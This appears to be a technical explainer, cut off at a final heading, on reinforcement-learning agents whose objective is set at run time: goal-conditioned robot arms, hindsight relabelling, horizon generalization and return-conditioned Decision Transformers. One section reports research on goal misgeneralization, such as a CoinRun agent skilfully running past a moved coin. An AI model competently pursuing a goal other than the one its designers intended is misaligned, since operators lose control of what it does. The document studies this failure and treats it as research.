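# Changing a trained agent's objective at run time without retraining

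## What it means to change an agent's objective at run time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent's designers choose the reward, and training adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, so that it pursues that one reward. Designers who later want a different objective usually have to retrain the agent. Some agents, however, take a description of the objective as an input, along with their observations of the world. An operator, either a person or another program, can then change the agent's objective without changing its weights.

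### State, action, reward and value

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a parcel around a looped corridor comes to a fork. To the left, the loading dock is 15 steps away. To the right, a storage shelf is 5 steps away, and the same dock is 12 steps beyond it. The robot's state, s, is what it observes, such as its position. Its action, a, is what it does next, here turning left or right. Its policy, π, is the trained rule that maps states to actions.

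At every step the robot receives a reward. Suppose that the designers want parcels at the dock: they set the reward to 1 on arrival there and 0 everywhere else. The return adds up the rewards still to come and usually counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, to the return if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so both turns at the fork would be worth nothing.

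The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return that one can expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Let that policy be to keep going in the direction chosen. Turning left at the fork then has a value of 0.86 and turning right a value of 0.84, so a well-trained robot turns left. Now move the reward from the dock to the shelf:

| Turn at the fork | Value with the reward at the dock | Value with the reward at the shelf |
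|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Right | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The corridors are the same in both columns, but the better turn is different. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of change as a family of problems that share their states, actions, physics and discount factor and differ only in the reward.

### Moving the objective from the weights to an input

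An ordinary policy, a = π(s), maps a state s to an action a. After training on the dock reward, it turns left at the fork, and no setting on the robot makes it turn right. The reward shaped the weights during training, but the finished policy does not take it as an input, so changing the reward function afterwards has no effect on a robot already in use.

An adjustable policy has the form a = π(s, input). During training, the input varies along with the behaviour it stands for, so the weights come to encode a family of behaviours and the input selects one of them. The input sets only part of the objective. The weights still determine what each input means, and they also encode any habit that training instilled regardless of the input, such as keeping clear of the racks.

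Four kinds of objective input recur in the research. With a target state, the operator enters the position of the dock or the shelf, and the policy tries to reach it. With a requested return, the operator specifies a score for the policy to collect. Under the dock reward, the policy should turn left if the requested score is 0.86 and right if it is 0.84. With weights on named quantities, the operator sets how much each item on a fixed list counts, such as parcels delivered, battery used and near-collisions. With a task vector, a program condenses the operator's reward function into a list of numbers, usually written z, which the policy takes as input.

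### Retraining and replanning

Without an objective input, an operator can still change what an agent does by retraining it or by letting it plan.

Retraining runs the learning process again with the new reward. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) say that a new task normally means training from scratch, with many samples of the new reward. How long this takes depends on the task. DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside a learned model of its surroundings, needed 17 days of training to make diamonds in the video game Minecraft, as Murphy reports. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) worked with a simulated human body that takes 30 actions per second. A training run lasted 30 million steps, or about eleven and a half days of continuous movement, although a simulator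 need not run in real time. For comparison with their adjustable agent, they trained a specialist five times for each of 45 rewards and 50 target poses, 475 runs in total.

Replanning requires no further learning. The agent has a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and it searches the model for actions that lead to high reward. With a new reward, the same search returns different actions. In model predictive control, a variant of this method, the agent searches for the best sequence of its next d actions, carries out the first one, and then searches again from the new state. An exhaustive search grows as (number of states × number of actions)^d, so even a toy world with 3 states and 2 actions has about 60 million branches at a depth of ten steps. Practical planners reduce the search by sampling. Model predictive control also has the limitation that it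 chooses each sequence without allowing for what the agent will observe along the way. In a small example from Murphy, such a planner gets a reward of 20, while one that could observe the result of its first move before choosing the next would be guaranteed 30.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared the speed of planning with that of a policy that takes the objective as an input, using the same simulated body. For an episode of 300 steps, or ten seconds of movement, a planner that used the true dynamics instead of a learned model took at least 30 minutes, and Diffuser, which plans with a generative model of whole trajectories, took about five hours. The policy took 12 seconds, ten to turn the new reward into a task vector and two to move. The researchers note that these times depend on the implementation. The planner with the true dynamics collected about 18 per cent more reward than the policy,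 and the retrained specialists collected more than the planner. The planner did badly when it had to rely on a learned model.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning means producing a policy for a newly given reward with no further learning or planning. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that the definition excludes both because each can create behaviour that the trained network did not already have, whereas an objective input can only select from existing behaviour. If a robot never learned in training to reverse out of a blocked corridor, no objective input will make it do so, though retraining might teach it to and a planner might find the manoeuvre. The boundary is somewhat blurred because certain methods search through their stored policies at run time, which takes longer the more policies there are. Di Ventura and colleagues treat a method as unambiguously zero-shot when its run-time computation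 does not grow with the number of stored policies.

### Three questions for every case

An objective input selects from what the agent learned in training, so three questions apply to every such agent: what objectives an operator can express, whether the agent's behaviour follows the input, and what happens when a request falls outside the range of training.

The form of an agent's input limits which objectives an operator can express. A full reward function assigns a number to every state, which is too much to feed into a network, so most zero-shot methods encode it as a fixed-length vector. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this is necessarily an approximation, because the space of reward functions contains more information than any such vector. Different objectives can therefore end up with the same vector, and one learned policy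 cannot be the best for all of them. For example, if a robot's only input is a position, "go to the dock" and "go to the dock but stay off the wet floor" produce the same input, and the operator cannot tell the robot which one is meant.

Whether behaviour tracks the input is a matter for measurement. One changes the input, holds everything else constant, and checks that the behaviour changes as requested. It may not change at all. If every robot in the training data turned left at the fork, whatever its input, then nothing in training has tied the input to the turn. Di Ventura and colleagues trace the shortfall from the best possible behaviour to three sources:

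- The encoding may have lost part of the reward function.
- The network may have learned its values or predictions imperfectly, for want of data or capacity.
- The step that extracts a policy may itself be inexact, for example because it searches only a few stored policies.

They then computed these errors for three methods in a grid world of 104 cells, which was small enough that nothing had to be estimated. The errors arose in different places depending on the method, but their totals were similar.

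A request can fall outside the training range because the input is new, such as a position in a wing of the building the robot has never entered, or because a familiar input arrives in an unfamiliar state. Touati and colleagues say their methods will not cover tasks too different from the actions in the training data, and Di Ventura and colleagues expect the fit of two of the grid-world methods to degrade on rewards far from those seen in training. From these warnings an operator can expect a lower score but can't tell what the agent will do while it scores badly, which can matter more to the operator.

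### Losing competence and losing obedience

Suppose the warehouse opens a second dock and the operator enters its position. The robot may hesitate at the fork and run into a rack, in which case it has lost competence because it fails at what the operator asked for. Or it may drive smoothly down the left corridor and put the parcel down at the old dock. It is then still skilled but has lost obedience, because it is doing a task that nobody requested and doing it well.

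Research on agents with fixed objectives makes the same distinction under other names. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "capability misgeneralization" for a policy that acts incompetently outside its training conditions and "goal misgeneralization" for one that competently advances a goal its designers did not intend. Its example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that had to open boxes with keys. Under new conditions, the agent kept collecting keys very efficiently, long after it had more than it could use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

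The two failures also call for different repairs. A better model of the world will probably help a clumsy planning agent make fewer mistakes, but it will help an agent with the wrong objective pursue that objective more efficiently.

It is often hard to tell which failure has occurred. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system was capable of the intended goal in the new setting and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) casts doubt on this distinction in practice, because a system pursuing a wrong goal often looks incapable as well. An objective input gives the operator evidence that an agent with a fixed objective can't provide. If the robot ignores the position of the new dock but drives without trouble to a point half a metre in front of it, the robot had the ability,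 and the fault lies in how the policy responds to the input.

Obedience can fail inside the training range too, so the distinction applies to all three questions and not only to the last.

### What the scores compare

Most of the evidence on adjustable agents comes from simulation. For Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid, a physics program called MuJoCo computes the body's movement 450 times a second, and the policy picks a new action 30 times a second. Falls do no damage in a simulator, and experimenters can start each trial from any state they want. But the results hold for the simulated world, which may be simpler than a real one. In Touati and colleagues' tests, for instance, the same action in the same state always had the same outcome, and they warn that their conclusions might differ where chance plays a part.

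Many of these agents train only on offline data, a fixed log of transitions that other programs collected earlier. Each entry records a state, an action and the state that followed. The log needs no rewards, and researchers can label it afterwards with whichever reward they like. Using the same log lets them compare learning methods without the result depending on how well each method explores. However, the agent cannot act during training to try what the log lacks.

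A raw return is hard to interpret, since 150 may be excellent under one reward and poor under another. Researchers therefore divide it by the return of a single-task reference, an agent trained from scratch for that objective alone. A score of 80 per cent means that the adjustable agent's return was four-fifths of the reference agent's.

The difficulty of this standard depends on the specialist. Touati and colleagues express their scores as a percentage of what TD3, a standard learning algorithm, achieved on the same log with the task's rewards filled in. Tirinzoni and colleagues, for their reward and goal tasks, let TD3 practise freely in the simulator and kept the best of five runs. Equal percentages in the two papers therefore do not mean equally good agents. A specialist trained only on a log is also limited by what the log contains. On one of the logs that Touati and colleagues used,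 the specialist did badly at every task for a four-legged robot, so an adjustable agent could come close to its score and still hardly walk.

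## A robot arm told where to put things

The simplest objective input is a target. A goal-conditioned policy, a = π(s, g), takes the state s and a goal g and outputs an action a intended to help reach a state that satisfies g. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained such policies on three tasks for a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In pushing, the arm moves a box across a table to a target position with its fingers locked so that it cannot grasp the box. In sliding, the arm must hit a puck along a long, slippery table with enough force that friction stops it at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, the arm must grip the box and lift it to a target point in the air.

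In all three tasks, the goal is a set of three coordinates for where the object should end up, so an operator can change the goal by changing those coordinates. The simulator drew a new target for every episode. In the pushing task, the target could be anywhere in a square 30 cm wide. At each step, the policy takes as input the positions of the gripper, the object and the target, and the gap between the gripper's fingers. It outputs a small movement of the gripper and a new gap.

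### Why random goals almost never pay

The arm received a reward of 0 for a step that left the object within a set distance of the target and −1 for every other step. A pushing or pick-and-place episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, and a sliding episode if it finished within 20 cm.

Researchers call such a reward sparse. It needs no tuning and matches what the operator wants. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random, and in pick-and-place it would have to find the box, grip it and carry it to one particular point before it received a 0. Until then all actions, good or bad, earn −1, so the rewards give the learning algorithm no basis for ranking them.

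Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a string of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and has n steps to match a random target string. With 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible strings, so an agent that explores at random will practically never reach the target, however varied its exploration. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 strings.

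The researchers tried to remedy this with several rewards for bringing the object closer to its target, but the arm learned none of the three tasks. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, presumably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction earned less reward than leaving the box alone.

### One failed push, stored twice

Their own remedy keeps the sparse reward and changes the goal after the fact. Suppose the box starts at (10, 10), measured in centimetres from a corner of the square, and the target is (25, 10). The arm catches the box at an angle, and the box comes to rest at (12, 22), almost 18 cm from the target. In a shortened episode of four steps, the rewards look like this:

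| Step | Box after the step | Reward for the target (25, 10) | Reward for the target (12, 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (11, 14) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (12, 19) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (12, 22) | −1 | 0 |

The training program handles the episode as follows:

1. It stores the four steps in a memory, the replay buffer, with the original target and a reward of −1 each.
2. It picks a replacement target that the episode did reach, here the box's resting place.
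3. It recomputes the rewards for the replacement target. Steps 3 and 4 left the box within 7 cm of it, so they now earn 0.
4. It stores the four steps a second time, with the new target and the new rewards.
5. The learning algorithm draws random batches from the buffer, in which both versions occur.

The second version is as accurate as the first, because the target affects which actions the arm chooses but not how a box moves when a gripper hits it. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. For the arm, the researchers used DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value.

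This failed push gives the arm no example of success at (25, 10), but it gives one at (12, 22), and many failed pushes give examples for many different targets. The replacement targets also get harder as training goes on. At first the arm barely moves the box, so the replacement targets are easy. As the arm improves, it pushes the box to places that were out of reach before.

The program can use replacement targets other than the object's final resting place. In the experiments, the best replacements were positions that the object reached after the stored step in the same episode, with four or eight replacements per step. Performance fell with more than eight because too few of the stored steps still had their original target.

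### With and without relabelling

Without relabelling, the arm learned none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen arrangements of box and target brought some progress, but only on sliding. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that with relabelling, the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly. They give success rates as learning curves averaged over five training runs. The arm mastered sliding, the most delicate task, only when the replacement targets came from later in the same episode. In the switch task, relabelling raised the number of switches the agent could handle from 13 to at least 50.

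To help the arm learn pick-and-place, the researchers started half of the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table instead of in the air.

In these experiments, the adjustable arm learned faster than an arm with a single fixed target. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when only one matters.

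The researchers then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm without further training, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The arm succeeded in two of five trials, because the simulator had always supplied exact positions during training and the camera's estimates were slightly off. After the researchers retrained the policy with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials is a small sample, and an arm with a true success rate of 70 per cent would succeed in all five about one time in six.

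### One value function for many goals

The idea of giving a learner its goal as an input is much older than the robot arm. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. It carried over knowledge from one goal to another and did better than ordinary Q-learning in a fairly large artificial environment with random outcomes.

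In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) brought the idea to neural networks. An ordinary value function V(s) estimates the return from a state s for one fixed goal. Their function, V(s, g), estimates the return for any state and any goal. To train it, they arranged observed values in a table by state and goal, factored the table into one vector per state and one per goal, and taught a network to produce those vectors. The network can also produce a vector, and therefore a value, for a goal that never occurred in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues built on this work.

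A network can estimate values for new goals because nearby goals have similar values. For the warehouse robot, the dock 15 steps away was worth 0.86. A point one step beyond the dock would be worth 0.85, and nearly the same actions lead to it, so what the network has learned about the dock is almost right for that point too. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) attribute this kind of generalization to the network's ability to interpolate.

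However, "nearby" has to mean a few steps apart, not a few centimetres apart. Two points on either side of a wall may be 10 cm apart and have very different values, and a network can get this wrong. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, in a maze where it first had to move away from its goal to get round a wall. A 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, despite the wall, while a 64-layer network gave values that followed the corridor.

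### How far goals generalize

The arm's success already shows one kind of generalization. Its targets came from a continuous range, so it hardly ever met the same one twice and had to interpolate between those it had practised. The switch task is a stronger example, because fifty switches have about a quadrillion patterns and training can have covered only a tiny fraction of them. In both tasks, though, the test goals were drawn the same way as the training goals.

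Distance is a harder test. An agent that has practised short trips may have visited every part of a building without ever having crossed it. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when short trips are enough. Their answer relies on the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Here d(s, g) is the estimated distance from state s to goal g, measured in travel time, and w is any waypoint. The distance from s to g may differ from the distance back, since it can be easy to push a box off a table and hard to put it back. If an agent's estimates satisfy the inequality and it always takes the action that most reduces the distance, it can choose the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. Myers and colleagues prove that if such an agent acts optimally for every pair of points up to some distance c apart, it also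 does so for pairs up to 2c apart, then 4c, and so on.

Real networks lose something at each doubling. Myers and colleagues write η for the share of successes that survives when the distance doubles, and they add up the distances an agent can cover, each weighted by its success rate:

Reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

The sum is 1 if nothing survives and 1.125 if η is 0.1. It grows without limit if η is 0.5 or more, although success at any particular distance may still be low. In a simple navigation task, agents with an ordinary distance measure had an η of about 0.5, and an agent whose network was built to obey the triangle inequality had about 0.8. If those rates held for five doublings, 3 per cent of successes would survive for the ordinary agents and 33 per cent for the other. The researchers also trained the ant on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some of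 its ability carried over, but no method generalized perfectly.

Wang and colleagues tested a related ability, but varied the network's depth instead of its distance measure. They trained the ant in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on three goals between 4 and 6 units away. With 4 layers the ant reached only the nearest goal, with 16 it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached even the farthest. To do so, it had to combine short trips it had practised into a longer, unfamiliar one, which researchers call stitching.

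Depth did not help in every setting. Wang and colleagues' ant collected its own experience during training, and part of the gain from depth came from better exploration. When a deep network had to learn from the experience of a shallow network that explored poorly, it did about as badly as another shallow network. In preliminary tests on fixed logs, networks with 4 layers often did best.

Those logs come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for goal-conditioned agents that train offline. It has 85 logs, and an agent's score on each task is how often it reaches five set goals. For the ant in a maze, one log contains trips between randomly chosen places, while another contains only trips of up to four maze cells, so the agent may have to join as many as eight of them to reach a goal. The following success rates, in per cent, are for HIQL, which picks an intermediate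 goal and then acts to reach it. HIQL scored highest of the six methods in each of these tests.

| Maze | Trained on longer trips | Trained on short trips only |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96 | 94 |
| Large | 91 | 67 |
| Giant | 65 | 2 |

The short trips barely reduced success in the medium maze but nearly eliminated it in the giant maze. Goals that involve several objects are difficult in a similar way. A simulated arm trained on a log of single blocks being picked up and put down had to arrange one to four blocks in a requested pattern. GCIQL, the best method for one and two blocks, succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts with one block, 40 per cent with two, 3 per cent with three and 0 per cent with four.

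The triangle inequality also has a drawback. QRL, a method built on it, was the only one of the six to get a simple moving point through the giant maze after training on short trips, with a success rate of 50 per cent. But in a maze with teleporters that sometimes lead to a dead end, its success rate was 4 per cent, against 86 per cent in a maze of the same size without teleporters. Park and colleagues explain that methods of this type are too optimistic where chance plays a part, because the methods value a lucky outcome as if the agent could bring it about at will.

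Myers and colleagues deal with new pairs of familiar places and expressly exclude places that training never covered, so their proof does not apply to a target outside the practised area. A success rate also does not distinguish an agent that can no longer move properly from one that pursues the wrong goal. An ant that fails to arrive in 98 per cent of attempts may have fallen over or walked to the wrong corner. Some scores on the benchmark do not involve changing goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses versions of the tasks that fix one goal and turn it into an ordinary reward.

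### What a target leaves out

A target specifies where an object should end up, but not how it should get there. In the pushing task, the arm learned a mixture of pushing the box and rolling it. Both earn the same reward because both bring the box to the target. If the box holds a full glass of water, the operator will care which method the arm uses, but can't specify it with the target's three coordinates.

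A more detailed target doesn't solve this, because it still specifies only the state the agent should reach and not the route. In OGBench, a goal is a complete state, so an operator who cares only where the ant stands also has to supply the position of its legs. Andrychowicz and colleagues allow any yes-or-no test on a state, so an operator could require a certain x coordinate and leave y open. Wang and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid a place to reach, and how it moved varied with the depth of its network. With 4 layers it fell over or threw itself towards the spot, and with 16 layers it walked there. In a maze, with 256 layers, it vaulted over the wall.

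The operator also can't tell the arm to avoid a cup on the table, just as the warehouse operator couldn't rule out the wet floor. In chemical engineering, where an operator may change a reactor's target temperature several times a day, researchers treat targets and limits separately. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) assign changing targets to goal-conditioned learning, and limits, such as a maximum temperature on the way to the target, to constrained learning. They add that the usual constrained methods keep within a limit only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems.

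The operator also cannot specify trade-offs, such as working more slowly to save power. The arm loses one point for every step before the object reaches the target, so its reward depends only on how long it takes. Adding the battery to the goal, as in "box at (12, 22), battery at 80 per cent", would set a battery level but not how many extra seconds a saving of one per cent is worth. The operator needs weights for that, instead of a target.

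### The agent that ran past the coin

A policy can also learn to pursue something other than its goal if the two always coincide in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* showed this in CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The agent had no input specifying its objective. In every training level, the coin was at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

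A success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50 per cent. The trained agent often picked up the coin only because it lay on its path, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Tests of whether behaviour follows an objective input need a similar comparison with an agent that ignores the input.

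More varied training reduces the problem. In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels reduced it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, the original researchers placed the cheese at random within one corner region, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large. *CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent keeps learning in the changed levels without reward information and comes to pursue the coin. This approach corrects the objective through further training, which an objective input is meant to make unnecessary.

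A goal-conditioned arm could fail in the same way. Suppose it sees the table through a camera, and a red cross always marks the requested spot in training. The arm could learn to push the box to the cross and ignore the coordinates, and the operator would find out only on entering new coordinates without moving the cross. Relabelling should offer some protection. The second version of the failed push pairs the target (12, 22) with images in which the cross is still at (25, 10), and the arm receives the reward of 0 for getting the box to the target coordinates rather than to the cross. But this works only as long as the arm misses, because once every box ends up on the cross, the replacement targets taken from the end of the episode are there too.

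## The Decision Transformer, which is asked for a score

Unlike the robot arm's operator, who enters a place, the operator of a Decision Transformer enters a score, which is the return (total reward) that the agent should collect during the episode. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained such agents on logs of Atari video games and of simulated robots that run, hop and walk. The operator can request more or less reward, but what earns reward stays the same.

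An operator may want the agent to get a low score. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer opponent in a game or a teaching tool, which should challenge beginners without overwhelming them.

### Labelling each step with what came after it

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies language models. It reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. Chen and colleagues write each logged episode as a sequence of three repeating items:

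R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Besides the state s and the action a, each step has a return-to-go, R̂, which is the undiscounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point per parcel and delivered 12 parcels in a logged shift. Its return-to-go is 12 at the start of the shift, 7 after the fifth delivery and 0 after the last. In training, the network reads a stretch of the sequence and predicts the robot's actions, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the logged actions. The network learns which actions tend to come before 12 more deliveries and which before 3. It never estimates the value of an action or works out which of two actions is better.

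These labels resemble the replacement targets for the robot arm. A shift with 3 deliveries is an accurate example of how to deliver 3 parcels, even though it is a poor example of how to deliver 12.

At run time, the agent works in a loop:

1. The operator enters the requested return, and the agent observes the first state.
2. The network predicts an action, and the agent carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward received from the request.
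4. The reduced request and the new state join the sequence, and the loop returns to step 2 until the episode ends.

If the operator requests 12 parcels and the robot has delivered 5, the network receives a request for 7 more, as it would have at that point in the logged shift.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reversal in 2019 under the name upside-down reinforcement learning. Ordinary methods predict returns from actions, whereas an upside-down agent takes the desired return as an input and predicts the action. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) credits the first proposals to this work and to another 2019 paper, on reward-conditioned policies. Chen and colleagues say their method differs in practice mainly in its network and in the longer history the network reads. In the game Breakout,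 their agent scored 267.5 when it could read the last 30 steps and 73.9 when it could read only the current one, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

When asked for a high score, the Decision Transformer was competitive with the offline learning algorithms of its time. On nine logs from D4RL, a standard collection of data for simulated robots, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns deliberately cautious value estimates, averaged 63.9. The Decision Transformer did especially well when rewards came late. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, pass through a second room and open a door in a third, and it received a reward only at the door. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 71.8 per cent of attempts and CQL in 13.1 per cent.

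Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best tenth of the episodes in each log. On the D4RL data this worked about as well as the Decision Transformer with a high request, so there a high request has roughly the same effect as discarding the worst nine-tenths of the episodes. On the Atari logs, which held 1 per cent of an earlier agent's training experience, the Decision Transformer did far better than imitation of the best tenth. Chen and colleagues suggest that it also learned from the poorer episodes.

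### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues tested whether the requested return affects the agent's score, since an agent might score highly whatever return is requested. They varied the request over a wide range and plotted the return achieved against the return requested. The two were strongly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in the Atari game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker.

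Requests above the best return in the log also worked to some extent in Seaquest, a submarine game. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent can sometimes extrapolate. But the agent still played badly, averaging 1,129 points in their main comparison, where they requested about five times the best return in the log. A professional player scores 42,055 points.

Requesting a higher return does not always work better, either. For most of the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues requested an expert's return. For HalfCheetah they requested half that, which worked better because its logs contained relatively low returns. Finding the best request takes trial runs, so an operator who has only the log cannot easily do it.

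### A request that only luck can meet

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that Atari games and the usual simulated robot tasks are deterministic or nearly so, and that this hides a serious weakness of return conditioning.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. A gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and a safe action always pays 5. The log contains 1,000 episodes, half of them gambles:

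| Action | Episodes returning 0 | Episodes returning 5 | Episodes returning 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 450 | 0 | 50 |
| Safe action | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Every episode that returned 10 was a gamble, so a request for 10 makes the agent gamble, and it averages 1. A request for 5 makes it take the safe action, which returns 5, five times the average from requesting 10. A request for 0 also makes it gamble, so it still gets 10 one time in ten. More data would not help, because the proportions in the table would stay the same.

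Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the general formula. Let β(a | s) be the share of times that the log takes action a in state s, and let P be the probability of a return g in the log. With unlimited data, the trained policy becomes:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

For a request of 10, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The result is higher for the action more likely to produce exactly the requested return, regardless of what else that action may produce. A method based on values would compare the average returns, 1 and 5, and choose the safe action.

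An operator who knows the odds can avoid this gamble by requesting 5. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case in which no request leads to the best behaviour. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise return 0. The policy that produced the log chose the good action in only 10 of 100 episodes. Nine of those 10 episodes returned 1, and so did 9 of the 90 episodes with the bad action. When asked for 1, the agent therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the log is 0, and requesting it makes the agent choose the bad action almost every time.

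In an example from Paster and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. One gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. It accounts for a third of the logged episodes that returned 1, so an agent asked for a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time. The agent averages −0.17, although always choosing the first action would guarantee 1.

### When an agent can meet a request

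Paster and colleagues prove a condition for an agent to meet a request reliably. Given the states and actions so far, knowing that the episode will meet the request must not change the odds of how the environment responds next. A request for a return of 10 breaks this condition, because knowing that the episode will return 10 reveals that the gamble will succeed. The condition holds for a request to use the safe action, because the agent alone chooses its action.

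They use this condition in a repair called ESPER, which labels each episode with an average return instead of its own:

1. A network sorts the logged episodes into groups. Training pushes it towards groups that reveal which actions the agent took, and away from groups that help a second network predict the outcomes of chance.
2. The program estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains as before, with these averages as its labels.

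In the example with the payment of 10, ideal groups would label every gamble 1 and every safe action 5. A request for 5 would still produce the safe action, and the model would no longer learn from the log to gamble in response to a request for 10.

Paster and colleagues tested the repair, ESPER, on three tasks where the best possible average score is 1. It raised the agent's best score from −0.02 to 1.00 in their gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The 2048 result may depend on how well the unrepaired agent was built. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, got 0.93 on the same task with a plain Decision Transformer, which is higher than ESPER's score.

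Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify three conditions under which the achieved return comes close to the request:

- From every starting state, the log reaches the requested return with a probability of at least α.
- At every step, the probability that the world departs from its usual response is at most ε.
- The request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in the run-time loop.

For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most:

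ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a maximum return of 10. If one logged episode in ten reaches the requested return and one step in a thousand deviates from its deterministic outcome, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100, or 1.2. If one step in a hundred deviates, the limit rises to 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. In a fully deterministic world, requesting the best achievable return produces the best behaviour, provided that the log contains that return.

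The log may have to be enormous to contain a score that leads the agent to the better choice. In another example, only the logged agent's choices are random, and it starts each episode by picking one of two branches. The better branch offers 1 point per step, but the logged agent rarely makes the right moves there, so its probability of collecting k points is roughly 0.1ᵏ. The poorer branch offers only half a point per step, but the agent makes the right moves more often, so the probability is roughly 0.25ᵏ. Among episodes with 3 points, those from the poorer branch outnumber the others by about 16 to 1, so an agent trained on this log and asked for 3 points takes the poorer branch. It takes the better branch only if asked for a score too high for the poorer one. With 20-step episodes, the log would need on the order of 10 billion episodes to include such a score. A method that learns values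 needs only examples of each individual move, because it can calculate what a series of good moves would earn.

That is stitching, the joining of parts of different episodes, which the ant in the maze also needed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that return conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues did see some stitching when they trained a network on 1,000 random walks through a small graph and used it to find shortest paths. About 16 per cent of its paths appeared in none of the walks. But that network also predicted which returns were achievable and set its own target returns, with a bias toward short paths, which the ordinary Decision Transformer doesn't do.

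### Making behaviour follow the request

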